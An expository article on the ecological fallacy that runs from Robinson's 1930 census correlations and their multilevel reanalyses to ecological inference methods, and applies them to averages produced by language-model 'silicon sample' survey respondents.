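# The ecological fallacy and simulated respondents: what averages from language-model agents can say about people

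## Simulated respondents and the step from groups to individuals

The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring a relationship among individuals from a relationship among groups, without assumptions that would justify the inference. "Ecological" data here are percentages or averages for everyone who lives in an area, such as a county or state. In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* that the two relationships can have opposite signs. In United States census data, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118 among individuals and −0.619 among nine regions.

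The same step from groups to individuals now arises with simulated respondents. A simulated respondent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues) prompted to answer a questionnaire as a described person. Papers also use the terms "synthetic respondent" and "silicon sample". *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) traces silicon sampling to work by Argyle and colleagues in 2023 and names three typical uses: estimating how opinion divides in a population, exploring how people who seldom take part in surveys might react, and trying out a questionnaire before real people see it. The output is usually a file with one row per simulated person, in the same format as data from a human survey.

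### How a simulated survey works

The researcher begins with a set of personas, which are written descriptions of the people the model is told to answer as. Many researchers take the attributes from real people. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, turned the recorded country, age, education, occupation and other characteristics of respondents to a European survey into text, and left out every answer they wanted the model to produce. Other researchers invent the personas or have a model generate them. In that case, they need to check both the mix of personas and the answers against the population.

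Each persona goes into a prompt together with a question. An invented example:

> You are a 52-year-old woman. You live in a suburb, work as a dental nurse and share one car with your husband. The city council plans to turn one lane of the main road into a bus lane. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), how do you feel about the plan? Reply with one number.

The model returns a number, say 7. Most models' answers are partly random, so the same prompt may produce a 6 on another run. The researcher repeats the procedure for hundreds or thousands of personas and averages the numbers, if necessary giving more weight to personas that are rarer in the file than in the population.

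Studies differ in how they prompt the model and what they record. Kumagae and Kaneko include up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers in each prompt, and shuffle answer options that have no natural order. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) uses the probability that the model assigns to each option instead of a single answer, and averages those probabilities over the personas. The prompt printed in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for "the most likely answer for this respondent" and a short reason. If 60 per cent of the people who fit a persona would support a plan, "support" is the most likely answer for every one of them, and a model that followed the instruction perfectly would return unanimous support.

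### Average, variance and correlation

Six invented people, three from a suburb and three from a city centre, are enough to define the statistics involved.

| Person | Home | Hours of driving per week | Support for the bus lane (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Suburb | 7 | 5 |
| B | Suburb | 5 | 7 |
| C | Suburb | 3 | 9 |
| D | Centre | 5 | 1 |
| E | Centre | 3 | 3 |
| F | Centre | 1 | 5 |

The six answers sum to 30, so the average support is 5. The average is 7 in the suburb and 3 in the centre.

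The variance measures how widely the answers spread. It is the average squared distance from the overall average, here (0 + 4 + 16 + 16 + 4 + 0)/6, or about 6.67. (The standard deviation is its square root, about 2.58.) The variance has two parts. For the between-group part, replace everyone's answer with the average of their group, which gives 7, 7, 7, 3, 3, 3. Each of these lies 2 away from the overall average, so the between-group variance is 4. For the within-group part, measure each person's distance from the average of their own group. The squared distances are 4, 0 and 4 in both places, and their average is about 2.67. The two parts add up to the total, and they always do:

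Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Here Y is the answer and X is the group or, in a simulated survey, the persona's profile. The conditional mean E[Y | X] is the average answer of all real people who share that profile. The share of the variance that lies between groups is 4/6.67 = 0.6. Statisticians write this share as η² and call η the correlation ratio.

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1. It is positive when high values of one attribute tend to go with high values of another, and negative when they tend to go with low values. Across the six people, the individual correlation between driving and support is about −0.13, so heavier drivers are slightly less keen on the bus lane. Within the suburb and within the centre, the correlation is exactly −1. But the ecological correlation, which is calculated from the group averages, is +1, because people in the suburb on average drive more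 (5 hours against 3) and support the plan more (7 against 3). With only two groups, that figure is bound to be extreme, since any two points lie on a straight line, but its sign is still informative.

The correlation reverses because the group averages reflect only part of the covariance, which is the correlation before rescaling. The covariance is the average product of each person's distances from the two averages. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026), a review of the statistical methods, splits it into between-group and within-group parts, as with the variance. For the six people, the between-group part is +2 and the within-group part is about −2.67, for a total of −0.67. Someone who has only the group averages can compute the +2 but not the −2.67.

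### Two fallacies that run in opposite directions

An analyst who knew only the averages for the suburb and the centre would commit the ecological fallacy by concluding that the more people drive, the more they like bus lanes. *Issues to Consider Before Initiating a Project in Medical Geography* gives a more familiar example. Regions with many tall people may have higher average salaries, but it does not follow that tall people earn more. Those regions may be richer for some other reason, and tall and short residents within each region may earn the same.

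The reverse error, inferring facts about groups from facts about individuals, is called the individualistic or atomistic fallacy. At a concert, a person who stands up sees better than the people who stay seated, but the view in the hall is no better when everyone stands than when everyone sits. Comparisons between individuals can also understate a group effect. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated residents of one town understates what vaccination does for the whole town, because the unvaccinated also catch fewer infections from their neighbours.

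Individual data are therefore not always better than group data. The epidemiological article *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes how decades of warnings about the ecological fallacy have encouraged an "individualistic primacy", the belief that associations among individuals are intrinsically more truthful. The right level depends on the question. Asbestos in a neighbourhood harms only the people exposed to it, so its effect on health is a question about individuals, whereas how fast an infection spreads through a town is a question about the town.

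Researchers using simulations can commit either the ecological or the individualistic fallacy. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes individual-level alignment, where each simulated agent behaves in a human-like way, from collective-level alignment, where the interactions of many agents reproduce realistic social dynamics. Inferring collective alignment from individual alignment alone would be the individualistic fallacy.

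### Four kinds of claim

The conclusions that researchers draw from simulated surveys fall into four kinds, and each needs different human data to check it.

| Kind of claim | Example | Human data that could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Population averages | Suburban residents average 7 out of 10 | Averages from a survey of the same population |
| The spread of answers | A third of suburban residents answer 5 or lower | The full distribution of answers in the suburb |
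| Relationships between attributes | Suburban residents who drive more support the plan less | Records that hold both attributes for each person |
| Particular people | Person C would answer 9 | Person C's own answer |

Other researchers draw similar distinctions. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues distinguish predictive validity (agreement person by person), distributional validity (agreement in the location, spread and shape of the answers) and substantive validity (agreement in the relationships that an analysis needs). They don't combine these into one score, because strength in one type does not make up for weakness in another that the intended use requires. Hou and Wang list six levels of evidence and treat differences between subgroups separately from overall averages.

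That separation is worthwhile because an overall average can be right while every group average is wrong. In one of Hou and Wang's worked examples, 30 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of an equally large group agree with a statement. A simulation that produces 50 per cent agreement in both groups gets the overall figure right but misses the 40-point difference between them. Errors can also cancel. Suppose the simulation overstates agreement by 10 points in both groups, giving 40 and 80 per cent, but also draws 70 per cent of its personas from the group that agrees less. Its overall figure is 52 per cent, close to the true 50. If the researcher then corrects only the mix of personas, the figure rises to 60 per cent, which is further from the true figure.

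A larger simulated sample doesn't help either if the model's answers are biased. Hou and Wang consider a case in which 45 per cent of people agree with a statement but the model generates agreement 50 per cent of the time. A nominal 95 per cent confidence interval (a range that should contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions) contains the human figure in 81.4 per cent of repetitions with 100 simulated respondents, but in only 10.9 per cent with 1,000. Adding respondents narrows the interval around the model's 50 per cent, so the interval is less likely to include the human 45 per cent.

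A simulation can match all the averages and still get the spread wrong. If it returned 7 for everyone in the suburb and 3 for everyone in the centre, it would match the overall average and both group averages, but its variance would be 4, compared with 6.67 among the people, a variance ratio of 0.6. Assigning more diverse personas does not guarantee more diverse behaviour. Wu and colleagues distinguish the two, and only the diversity of behaviour bears on a claim about spread. A wide spread is not enough by itself, because extra variation may come from bias or noise in the model, as D'Ecclesiis and colleagues point out.

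The relationship between two variables can change even when the distribution of each stays the same. If persons A and C exchange answers, so that A answers 9 and C answers 5, the suburb keeps its average, variance and list of answers, but the correlation between driving and support inside the suburb moves from −1 to +1. How a researcher asks the questions can also remove a relationship. If the model receives each question in a separate prompt, with no record of its earlier answers, two answers given under the same persona are connected only through what the persona contains. Hou and Wang show that the within-profile covariance is then zero by construction, however well the simulation reproduces the answers to each question. Kumagae and Kaneko compare whole respondents instead of pairs of questions, because a simulated population can match the human answers to every question and still consist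 of people whose combinations of answers no human gave.

Predicting particular people accurately may conflict with reproducing a realistic spread of answers. For someone who knows only a person's group, the guess that minimises the average squared error is the group average. For the six people, guessing the group average gives an average squared error of 2.67, the within-group variance, and produces no spread inside the groups. A simulation that instead drew each answer at random from the true answers of the person's group would, on average over many draws, reproduce the human spread, but its expected squared error would be 5.33, exactly twice as large. A simulation can therefore get better at predicting individuals while representing the population less accurately, so researchers have to decide which they want before judging the result.

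### What a simulated record stands for

The sociologists whom Robinson criticised wanted to know about individuals but had figures for areas. He wrote that they used ecological correlations simply because correlations among individuals were not available. Each percentage still summarised real and varied people, and anyone who obtained their records could have computed the missing correlation.

A simulated survey can supply any number of individual records, but they may lack the variation found among real people. Suppose a model answers both the driving question and the bus-lane question with whatever is typical of the suburb or the centre. The file then holds three rows with 5 hours and a score of 7, and three rows with 3 hours and a score of 3. The correlation across these six rows is +1, the same as the ecological correlation, whereas the real individual correlation is −0.13. The +1 can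 be mistaken for an individual correlation because each row describes one "person", and there are no fuller records to consult. Even the averages are predictions about people, which a human survey has to confirm.

Suppose that simulated and human averages agree for every group in which someone has compared them. What further evidence would justify using the simulated records to infer how much human answers vary within those groups, how two attributes correlate among real people, or how a particular person would answer?

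## Census data: Robinson's 1950 demonstration and its reanalyses

The 1930 United States census counted illiterate people aged ten and over and split the count by race and by country of birth. Robinson could therefore calculate the same correlation across areas and across persons.

| Attributes | Nine divisions | 48 states | Persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
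| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | −0.619 | −0.526 | 0.118 |

The Census Bureau groups the states into nine divisions, such as New England. For each division, Robinson took the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate, which in New England were 1.1 and 3.6. His figure of 0.946 is the correlation between these two percentages across the nine divisions, weighted by population. The weighting hardly matters, since the unweighted correlation is 0.944.

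The individual correlation comes from a fourfold table, which sorts the whole population by both attributes at once. The counts are in thousands.

| | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | 1,512 | 2,406 | 3,918 |
| Literate | 7,780 | 85,574 | 93,354 |
| Total | 9,292 | 87,980 | 97,272 |

For two yes-or-no attributes, the correlation is the difference between the two diagonal products, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

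r = (1,512 × 85,574 − 2,406 × 7,780) / √(3,918 × 93,354 × 9,292 × 87,980) ≈ 0.20

(To three decimals these rounded counts give 0.202, where Robinson printed 0.203.)

Illiteracy rates differed greatly between the races, even though the individual correlation was only 0.20. In the table, 16.3 per cent of Black people were illiterate, compared with 2.7 per cent of white people, a sixfold gap. An account of the debate from Harvard Medical School calls the correlation "weak", which is a fair description of the coefficient but not of the gap. The coefficient is low partly because the country had 9.3 million Black people and only 3.9 million illiterate people, so the two groups could not fully coincide. Even if every illiterate person had been Black, the individual correlation would have reached only 0.63, still below the ecological correlation of 0.946.

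### Margins and cells

Robinson attributed the discrepancy to the different parts of the table that each correlation uses. The individual correlation depends on the cells, which count the people with each combination of attributes. The ecological correlation depends only on the margins, the row and column totals for each area, and many different sets of cells fit the same margins.

New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents, out of 6.7 million. Those totals determine its point on the plot, but not how many of the Black residents were illiterate. The correlation within New England depends on that number.

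| Black residents of New England who are illiterate | Correlation inside New England |
|---|---|
| None | −0.02 |
| 4,000 (the census count) | 0.01 |
| All 76,000 | 0.55 |

The ecological correlation would be 0.946 in all three cases. A simulated survey that matched both percentages in every division would also leave the individual-level correlation undetermined.

According to Demographic Chartbook's *Percent Illiterate by Sex and Broad Age Group of the Population* (2015), 8.3 per cent of people aged ten and over in the South were illiterate in 1930, compared with 2.7 per cent in both the North and the West. These rates imply that differences between the three regions accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variance in illiteracy, and that the rest was among people living in the same region. An ecological correlation can be close to 1 and still describe only the small part of the variance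 that lies between regions.

### Why the sign reversed for immigrants

Robinson chose foreign birth as his second example because he knew what sign the correlation should have. Immigrants had less schooling on average than people born in the country, so they should have been more likely to be illiterate. His table shows that they were, with illiteracy rates of 9.9 per cent for the foreign-born and 3.1 per cent for the native-born. But the census divisions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy.

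This happened because most immigrants settled in the North and the West, where nearly all of their native-born neighbours could read. Few went to the South, where illiteracy was high for reasons that had little to do with immigration. Goldin's *Illiteracy rate, by race and nativity* gives national rates for 1930 of 1.6 per cent among native-born white people, 10.8 per cent among foreign-born white people, and 16.4 per cent among Black people and other races. Most Black Americans lived in the South, and they counted among the native-born.

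Two invented regions with equal populations reproduce the pattern.

| | Foreign-born share | Illiterate among foreign-born | Illiterate among native-born | Illiterate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 20% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Region 2 | 2% | 10% | 8% | 8.0% |

In both regions, immigrants are more often illiterate than natives. Yet the region with ten times the share of immigrants has about a third of the illiteracy rate, because its natives are much less often illiterate than natives in the other region. An analyst who saw only the first and last columns would conclude that immigrants are more often literate than natives.

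### Larger areas and higher correlations

Both of Robinson's ecological correlations are further from zero when calculated across nine divisions than across 48 states. Gehlke and Biehl had noticed the same tendency in 1934, when they merged adjacent census tracts (areas about the size of a neighbourhood) and found that the correlations grew.

Merging areas has two opposing effects on the correlation between them. Larger areas contain a greater mixture of people, which raises the correlation within areas and by itself lowers the correlation between them. But merging also makes the areas more alike, because it averages out the peculiarities of single states. A state with more illiteracy than its racial mix would suggest weakens the correlation across states. Averaging it with its neighbours largely removes this deviation, while the broad contrast between the South and the rest of the country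 remains. Robinson used an equation relating the ecological correlation to the individual correlations in the whole population and within areas, and concluded that the second effect is considerably stronger.

The tendency Robinson described has exceptions. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proves that coarser areas can give lower correlations when the variation in the two variables is split differently between local and regional scales. The correlation also depends on where the boundaries run. In one of Huang's simulations, the correlation is 0.35 at the finest scale, but grouping the same 400 small units into 20 connected zones can give anything from −0.95 to 1.00. Finding such extreme values takes a deliberate search using the data. The Census Bureau did not draw its divisions to produce a correlation with literacy, so Robinson's figures show how much individual and area correlations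 can differ under ordinary administrative boundaries.

### Robinson's verdict

Robinson concluded that ecological correlations cannot validly stand in for individual ones. He accepted that the two could be equal in theory, but thought the only reasonable assumption in practice was that they almost certainly differ.

Robinson's immigrant example contradicts part of his argument, the claim that relationships are never stronger among similar people than among people at large. He used this claim to rule out equal individual and ecological correlations, which require the average correlation within areas to be at least as large as the correlation in the whole population. In the example, the total covariance between foreign birth and illiteracy is positive and the part between divisions is negative. The part within divisions must therefore be larger than the total, and the average correlation within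 divisions must be larger than the whole-population correlation of 0.118. His warning does not depend on the mistaken claim, since the two correlations would be exactly equal only by coincidence.

Robinson knew that his conclusion cast doubt on well-known work, and he listed examples, including Shaw's research on delinquency areas, Gosnell's analyses of the Chicago vote, and Ogburn's studies of how women voted and why crime varied among cities. Others had used the same method to study birth rates, school attendance in Texas, and climate and tuberculosis. Robinson showed that the evidence in these studies could not support conclusions about individuals, but he did not recalculate any of the results or show that the conclusions were false.

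Robinson also assumed that the researchers' "obvious purpose" was to learn about individuals. Herbert Menzel replied in the same year that correlations between groups can be interesting in themselves. A city deciding where to put a clinic, for instance, needs to know which conditions occur together in the same districts, whether or not they occur in the same people. Starmans (2018), in *Expeditie Robinson*, finds the assumption odd in a sociology journal, since Émile Durkheim, a founder of the discipline, had explained social facts by other social facts and not by the preferences of individuals. On this view, the error is moving between the group level and the individual level without saying so.

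### An older idea and a later name

The psychologist E. L. Thorndike had made Robinson's main point in 1939. He wrote that a correlation between groups will not hold for the individuals in them "save in very special circumstances". To show this, he constructed an example with twelve imaginary city districts, giving each resident an intelligence score and a number of rooms per person in the home. An online reconstruction, *The ecologocal fallacy* (sic), recalculates the correlations from his tables and finds a few miscounted cells in the combined table, which do not affect the result.

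| Thorndike's data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Residents within each district | 0 |
| All residents together | 0.45 |
| Averages of the twelve districts | 0.91 |

The middle figure, 0.45, is an individual correlation, calculated from one record per person, but it comes entirely from differences between districts. Within a district, knowing how much space someone has gives no information about that person's score. A correlation calculated from individual records therefore may not describe how people in the same group differ from one another. Researchers whose simulated respondents share profiles need to check the correlation within profiles as well as across the whole file.

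Neither Thorndike nor Robinson used the phrase "ecological fallacy", although some later accounts credit Robinson with it. The reconstruction of Thorndike's example traces the phrase to a 1958 article by the sociologist Hanan Selvin on Durkheim's *Suicide*. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (Gelman, 2011) quotes a passage in which the psychometricians Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer also credit Selvin.

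### The multilevel reanalysis

The figure of 0.203 combines very different places, as Robinson's own tables show, though he treated it as the correct value that the group data had distorted. He printed the fourfold tables for four of the nine divisions: New England, Middle Atlantic, East North Central and Pacific. Subtracting them from the national table gives the combined counts for the other five, which include the whole South.

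| | Black illiteracy | White illiteracy | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four divisions in the North and West | 4.1% | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| The other five divisions | 19.2% | 2.9% | 8.1 |

The odds are the number of illiterate people divided by the number of literate people. White illiteracy was nearly the same in both parts of the country, but Black illiteracy was almost five times as high in the second part, where about 80 per cent of Black Americans lived. A single national correlation cannot show how much the relationship between race and literacy depended on place.

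Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting Robinson*, put this dependence at the centre of their analysis. They went back to the 1930 census and fitted a multilevel model, a regression that estimates differences between persons and differences between states together. The outcome was the logarithm of the odds of being illiterate. At the individual level they distinguished native-born white, foreign-born white and Black people. At the state level they recorded whether a state had Jim Crow laws on education, the laws that segregated schools by race. In outline, the model for a person of group g in state s is:

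log odds of illiteracy = a(g) + b(g) × JimCrow(s) + u(g, s)

The term a(g) is the group's baseline, and b(g), which may vary by group, is the difference associated with segregation laws. The term u(g, s) covers anything else that makes the group's illiteracy unusually high or low in state s.

States differed substantially in illiteracy, and their racial and nativity makeup did not account for the differences. Among individuals, the associations between race or nativity and illiteracy became considerably weaker once the model allowed for state effects. The variation between states was largest for white people and smallest for foreign-born white people. Both Black and white residents had higher illiteracy in states with Jim Crow education laws, and the difference was largest for Black residents.

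Subramanian and colleagues describe this last result as a strong effect of the laws. This causal reading is plausible because segregated schools gave Black children a worse education. But the states with such laws were mostly in the South and also differed from other states in income and in how many people farmed. A model whose only state-level predictor is the presence of the laws cannot separate their effect from the effects of these other differences. The weaker claim, that individual race and nativity leave much of the variation between states unexplained, does not depend on the causal reading.

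In their reanalysis, Subramanian and colleagues also argue that by persuading researchers that only individual data count, Robinson's article encouraged the individualistic fallacy and drew attention away from the settings in which people live. They connect its success with the rise after the Second World War of methodological individualism, the doctrine that social science should explain events through individuals. According to the account from Harvard Medical School, Robinson took his figures from page 1219 of the census volume, and two pages later the volume listed Black and white illiteracy state by state.

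Glenn Firebaugh, a sociologist who wrote a commentary on the reanalysis, puts more of the blame on Robinson's readers. He thinks Robinson showed the danger of one particular inference, and others exaggerated it into a rule against group data. But Robinson's closing words give some support to the charge against Robinson himself. He hoped his article would prevent "meaningless correlations" and encourage "meaningful" ones, by which he meant correlations between properties of individuals.

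Subramanian called Robinson's calculations "flawless" in 2009, but in 2011 he co-wrote an article of methodological corrections to them with Manfred te Grotenhuis and Rob Eisinga. Starmans reports that te Grotenhuis found several small, previously unnoticed errors and inaccuracies, repeated Robinson's study, and ran a multilevel analysis on the original data. Starmans judges that the errors do not diminish the importance of Robinson's article.

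*Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* observes that many medical papers still list the ecological fallacy among their limitations, even though they model individual outcomes with multilevel regression. The phrase has come to express a general distrust of area-level measures.

### Voting, and how often the levels disagree

The 1968 presidential election is a later example. The segregationist George Wallace received a higher share of the vote in regions with a higher percentage of Black residents, but surveys after the election found that Black voters were less likely than others to choose him. Firebaugh concludes that non-Black voters must have been more likely to vote for Wallace when they lived in areas with many Black residents. The regional data were therefore informative about non-Black voters and their surroundings, but only in combination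 with the surveys, which showed how individuals of each race voted.

Andrew Gelman and colleagues described a similar reversal for income in American presidential elections around 2000. Richer states tended to vote Democratic, while richer voters within a state tended to vote Republican, so inferring individual behaviour from the state results would get the direction wrong. Income also made a large difference to how people voted in a poor state such as Mississippi and much less in a rich one such as Connecticut, and estimating one national relationship from individual data would miss this variation.

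These cases prove that individual and ecological correlations can differ widely in real populations, even in sign. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because Robinson offered his two pairs of attributes as illustrations, and Firebaugh used the Wallace vote in the same way. Estimating the frequency would require attribute pairs chosen without knowing how their correlations compared. In Robinson's data, the ecological correlation for race had the right sign but greatly exaggerated the individual one, while the ecological correlation for foreign birth had the wrong sign. An analyst with only the percentages could not have told which correlation had the wrong sign.

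## Statistical theory: when group data can reveal individual relationships

Inferring individual behaviour from group data is a fallacy only when nothing justifies the inference. In a precinct where every voter is Black, the precinct's result shows how its Black voters voted. In mixed areas, the inference requires further assumptions, and since the 1950s statisticians have worked out which ones are sufficient.

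Most of their methods start from the same identity. Let X be the share of an area's residents who are Black and Y the share who are illiterate. Then

Y = pX + q(1 − X)

where p is the illiteracy rate among the area's Black residents and q is the rate among its other residents. The equation holds by arithmetic. The census margins give X and Y, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. Collecting more areas does not help, as Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference*, explain, because each new area brings one more equation and two more unknowns.

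### Bounds from the margins alone

Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis showed in 1953 how much an analyst can learn without any assumption about behaviour. Suppose an area has N residents, of whom B are Black and I are illiterate, and let a be the unknown number who are both. This number cannot exceed B or I. It also cannot be smaller than I − (N − B), because at most N − B of the illiterate residents are not Black. Therefore

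max(0, I + B − N) ≤ a ≤ min(B, I)

and dividing by B gives the limits on p.

In Robinson's national table, B is 9,292 thousand and I is 3,918 thousand. The white population was large enough to include every illiterate person, so the lower limit is 0. The upper limit is 3,918/9,292, or 42 per cent, and the true share was 16 per cent. These margins allow an individual correlation anywhere between −0.07 and 0.63, so they do not determine even its sign.

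In New England, all or none of the 76,000 Black residents could have been illiterate, so the limits on p are 0 and 100 per cent. The same margins give much narrower limits for white residents. At least 168,000 of the 244,000 illiterate residents must have been white, so the white illiteracy rate was between 2.5 and 3.7 per cent.

Duncan and Davis's example, which Cho and Manski reproduce, has the same lopsided result. Among employed women in Chicago in 1940, the margins limit the share working in domestic service to between 1.6 and 8.8 per cent for white women, but allow anything from 0 to 100 per cent for non-white women. The bounds are often least informative about the minority the researcher wants to study.

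Data from smaller areas can narrow these bounds. The political scientist Gary King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, points out that analysts often computed bounds from the totals for a whole district, when averaging the bounds of its precincts would have given a narrower range. In Robinson's data, using separate margins for the four divisions he printed and for the rest of the country combined lowers the national upper bound on Black illiteracy only from 42 to 40 per cent. The bounds narrow more where precincts are segregated, because the overall rate in a precinct with only one group is that group's rate.

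Huang extends the bounds from yes-or-no attributes to any variables between 0 and 1, and suggests using the width of the resulting interval as an "ecological fallacy index". Cho and Manski consider even wide bounds useful, because researchers who disagree about assumptions can still agree on the bounds. Narrowing them requires the analyst to add assumptions or data.

### Goodman's regression

Leo Goodman proposed the best-known addition, also in 1953. Suppose that p and q are the same in every area. This is the constancy assumption, and it turns the identity into a straight line:

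Y = q + (p − q)X

The analyst plots the areas and fits a regression line. The line's height at X = 0 estimates q, and its height at X = 1 estimates p.

Robinson's figures allow a test with five areas: the four printed divisions and the rest of the country. A line fitted to these areas, weighted by population, gives an illiteracy rate of 23 per cent for Black people and 2.0 per cent for white people. The true rates are 16.3 and 2.7 per cent. The estimated gap, which is the slope of the line, is about one and a half times the true one. The ecological correlation across the same areas is 0.92, more than four times the individual correlation of 0.20. The correlation is more distorted than the slope because it depends on how widely illiteracy varies, and averaging removes most of that variation.

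The method can also produce impossible estimates. For the two invented regions used earlier to explain Robinson's reversed sign, Goodman's line gives immigrants an illiteracy rate of −20 per cent, although their true rate was 10 per cent in both regions. The error arises because the natives' rate differed between the regions, and the regression counts that difference as an effect of the immigrant share.

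The 1968 vote for George Wallace is a real example. White support for him rose with the Black share of an area, so q was not constant. In *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) plot Wallace's votes as a share of each county's voting-age population against the county's Black share. The line slopes down in South Carolina and up in North Carolina. Extending the North Carolina line to an all-Black county would imply that Black residents favoured him. But in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3 per cent of Black respondents who said they had voted reported voting for Wallace.

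Goodman wrote that the method could support conclusions about individuals "in very special circumstances", but he did not recommend it for general use. King suggests calling the usual practice "Goodman's regression when Goodman's assumptions are not met".

Cho and Manski use two invented precincts to show how much the estimates depend on the assumption. In one, 30 per cent of voters are Black and 60 per cent of the vote is Democratic. In the other, the figures are 45 and 51 per cent. Under constancy, about 19 per cent of Black voters and 78 per cent of white voters chose the Democrat. The neighbourhood model, which David Freedman and colleagues put forward in 1991, assumes instead that Black and white voters in the same precinct vote alike. It reproduces the election returns exactly, as constancy does, but implies that 54 per cent of Black voters and 55 per cent of white voters chose the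 Democrat.

Freedman and colleagues meant their model to demonstrate this dependence, not to be a serious description of voters. King objects that the model contradicts decades of survey evidence on race and voting. It also has a logical weakness, because a model that holds for one set of precinct boundaries will generally not hold for another.

### Aggregation bias as a formula

Constancy is stricter than Goodman's method needs. The rates may vary from place to place, provided the variation is unrelated to the areas' composition and size. A formula for regression slopes makes clear why composition matters. A slope is the average difference in Y that goes with a one-unit difference in X. For any division of people into groups,

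b(total) = η² × b(between) + (1 − η²) × b(within)

Here η² is the share of the variance of X that lies between groups. The between-group slope comes from the group averages, the within-group slope from comparing members of the same group, and the total slope from all individuals pooled together.

For the six invented people from the suburb and the city centre, X is hours of driving and Y is support for the bus lane. The between-group slope is +2, the within-group slope is −1, and 3/11 of the variance in driving lies between the two places. The total slope is therefore (3/11) × 2 − (8/11) × 1 = −2/11.

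Aggregation bias is the difference between b(between) and b(total). King credits the political scientist Bradley Palmquist with an instructive way of writing it:

b(between) − b(total) = (1/η² − 1) × (b(total) − b(within))

The factor in the first bracket can be very large. In the five census areas, only about 6 per cent of the variance in race lies between areas, so the factor is about 15. The gap in illiteracy between Black and white people is 13.5 percentage points in the whole population and 13.0 points within areas. This half-point difference, multiplied by 15, produces the error of about 7 points in Goodman's estimate of the gap. An analyst can calculate the factor from the margins, but not the difference it multiplies.

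In 1978 Firebaugh stated a rule for when the bias disappears. Suppose that a person's answer depends both on their own X and on the average X of their group:

Y = a + b × (own X) + c × (group average of X) + error

The within-group slope is then b and the between-group slope is b + c. When c is zero, both equal the total slope. Group data therefore give the individual slope without bias if the group average of X makes no difference to Y once the individual's own X is held fixed. The data for the six invented people fit the equation exactly, with a = −3, b = −1 and c = 3. A person's support falls by one point for each extra hour they drive and rises by three points for each extra hour in the local average.

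The coefficient c can be non-zero even when neighbours do not influence one another. Anything that differs between areas and is correlated with the average of X will make it non-zero. In Robinson's immigrant data, this happened because immigrants settled where the natives could read. The rule's condition cannot be checked from group averages alone, since regression on them estimates only the sum b + c.

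Economists faced the same problem when they tried to infer the behaviour of households from national totals. Henri Theil showed in 1954 that a coefficient in an equation for totals generally mixes several coefficients from the equations for individuals.

How people came to be in their groups affects the size of the bias. King explains that grouping would cause no bias if officials drew boundaries to separate people by X. Random grouping causes none on average, though single estimates may be far off. Grouping people by the outcome does cause bias, so he warns against estimating party support from districts that politicians drew along party lines. Shively (1969), in *“Ecological” Inference*, suspected that grouping by the outcome caused many of the impossible percentages that Goodman's method produced. He saw little value in merely forcing estimates into the range from 0 to 100, since an error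 of ten points is as harmful inside the range as outside it.

Allowing the rates to depend on composition does not solve the problem either. If p and q each follow a straight line in X, the analyst must estimate four quantities, but the regression supplies at most three coefficients. Jiang, King and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, accept this limit and derive bounds intended to improve on those of Duncan and Davis. To test the approach, they collected 8,430 datasets in which the true answer was known, whereas earlier work had relied on about a dozen.

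### King's combination of bounds and regression

King's 1997 book combined two approaches that had developed separately, Goodman's regression, which doesn't use the bounds, and the bounds themselves, which are calculated without assuming any similarity between areas. King starts from the fact that a precinct's margins restrict p and q to a line. In one Pennsylvania precinct, 88 per cent of residents of voting age were Hispanic and turnout was 19 per cent. Hispanic turnout must then have been between roughly 7 and 21 per cent, while turnout among the others could have been anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Because the precinct's total turnout is fixed, higher turnout in one group means lower turnout in the other.

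The statistical model adds an assumption about where each precinct falls on its line. It treats the pairs (p, q) as draws from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that both rates stay between 0 and 1. The analyst estimates this distribution from all the lines together and uses it to find the most plausible section of each line. The method gives every precinct an estimate that is always within the bounds, with a measure of uncertainty, whereas Goodman's regression gives only one pair of rates for the whole district.

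King tested the model on data with known answers, including voter registration by race in the American South and literacy by race in 1910. He reported that its estimates were accurate even when aggregation bias was high, although he wrote that no method could be accurate in every instance. The book attracted newspaper coverage, and Douglas Rivers, in a 1998 review, described its claim as "a seemingly impossible feat".

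The main criticism of King's model is that it still relies on the assumption that causes the problem. Its basic form draws each pair of rates without regard to the precinct's composition, and Kuriwaki and McCartan show that this amounts to the same condition that Goodman's regression needs. Cho and Manski cite simulations in which the two methods gave virtually identical estimates in the vast majority of cases. They add that when the assumptions fail, both King's estimates and his measures of uncertainty are unreliable. Freedman and colleagues had already reported in a 1998 review that the model gave wrong estimates in their test data and that its diagnostics did not reliably warn of this.

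King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that the reviewers had misunderstood his approach, the earlier literature and their own analyses. He also complained that they had refused to share their data and software, which kept him from checking their results. That is a fair complaint about the tests, but it does not affect the algebraic point. King's book includes extensions for cases where the rates vary with composition, but they require further information or assumptions.

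### Ecological inference as a missing-data problem

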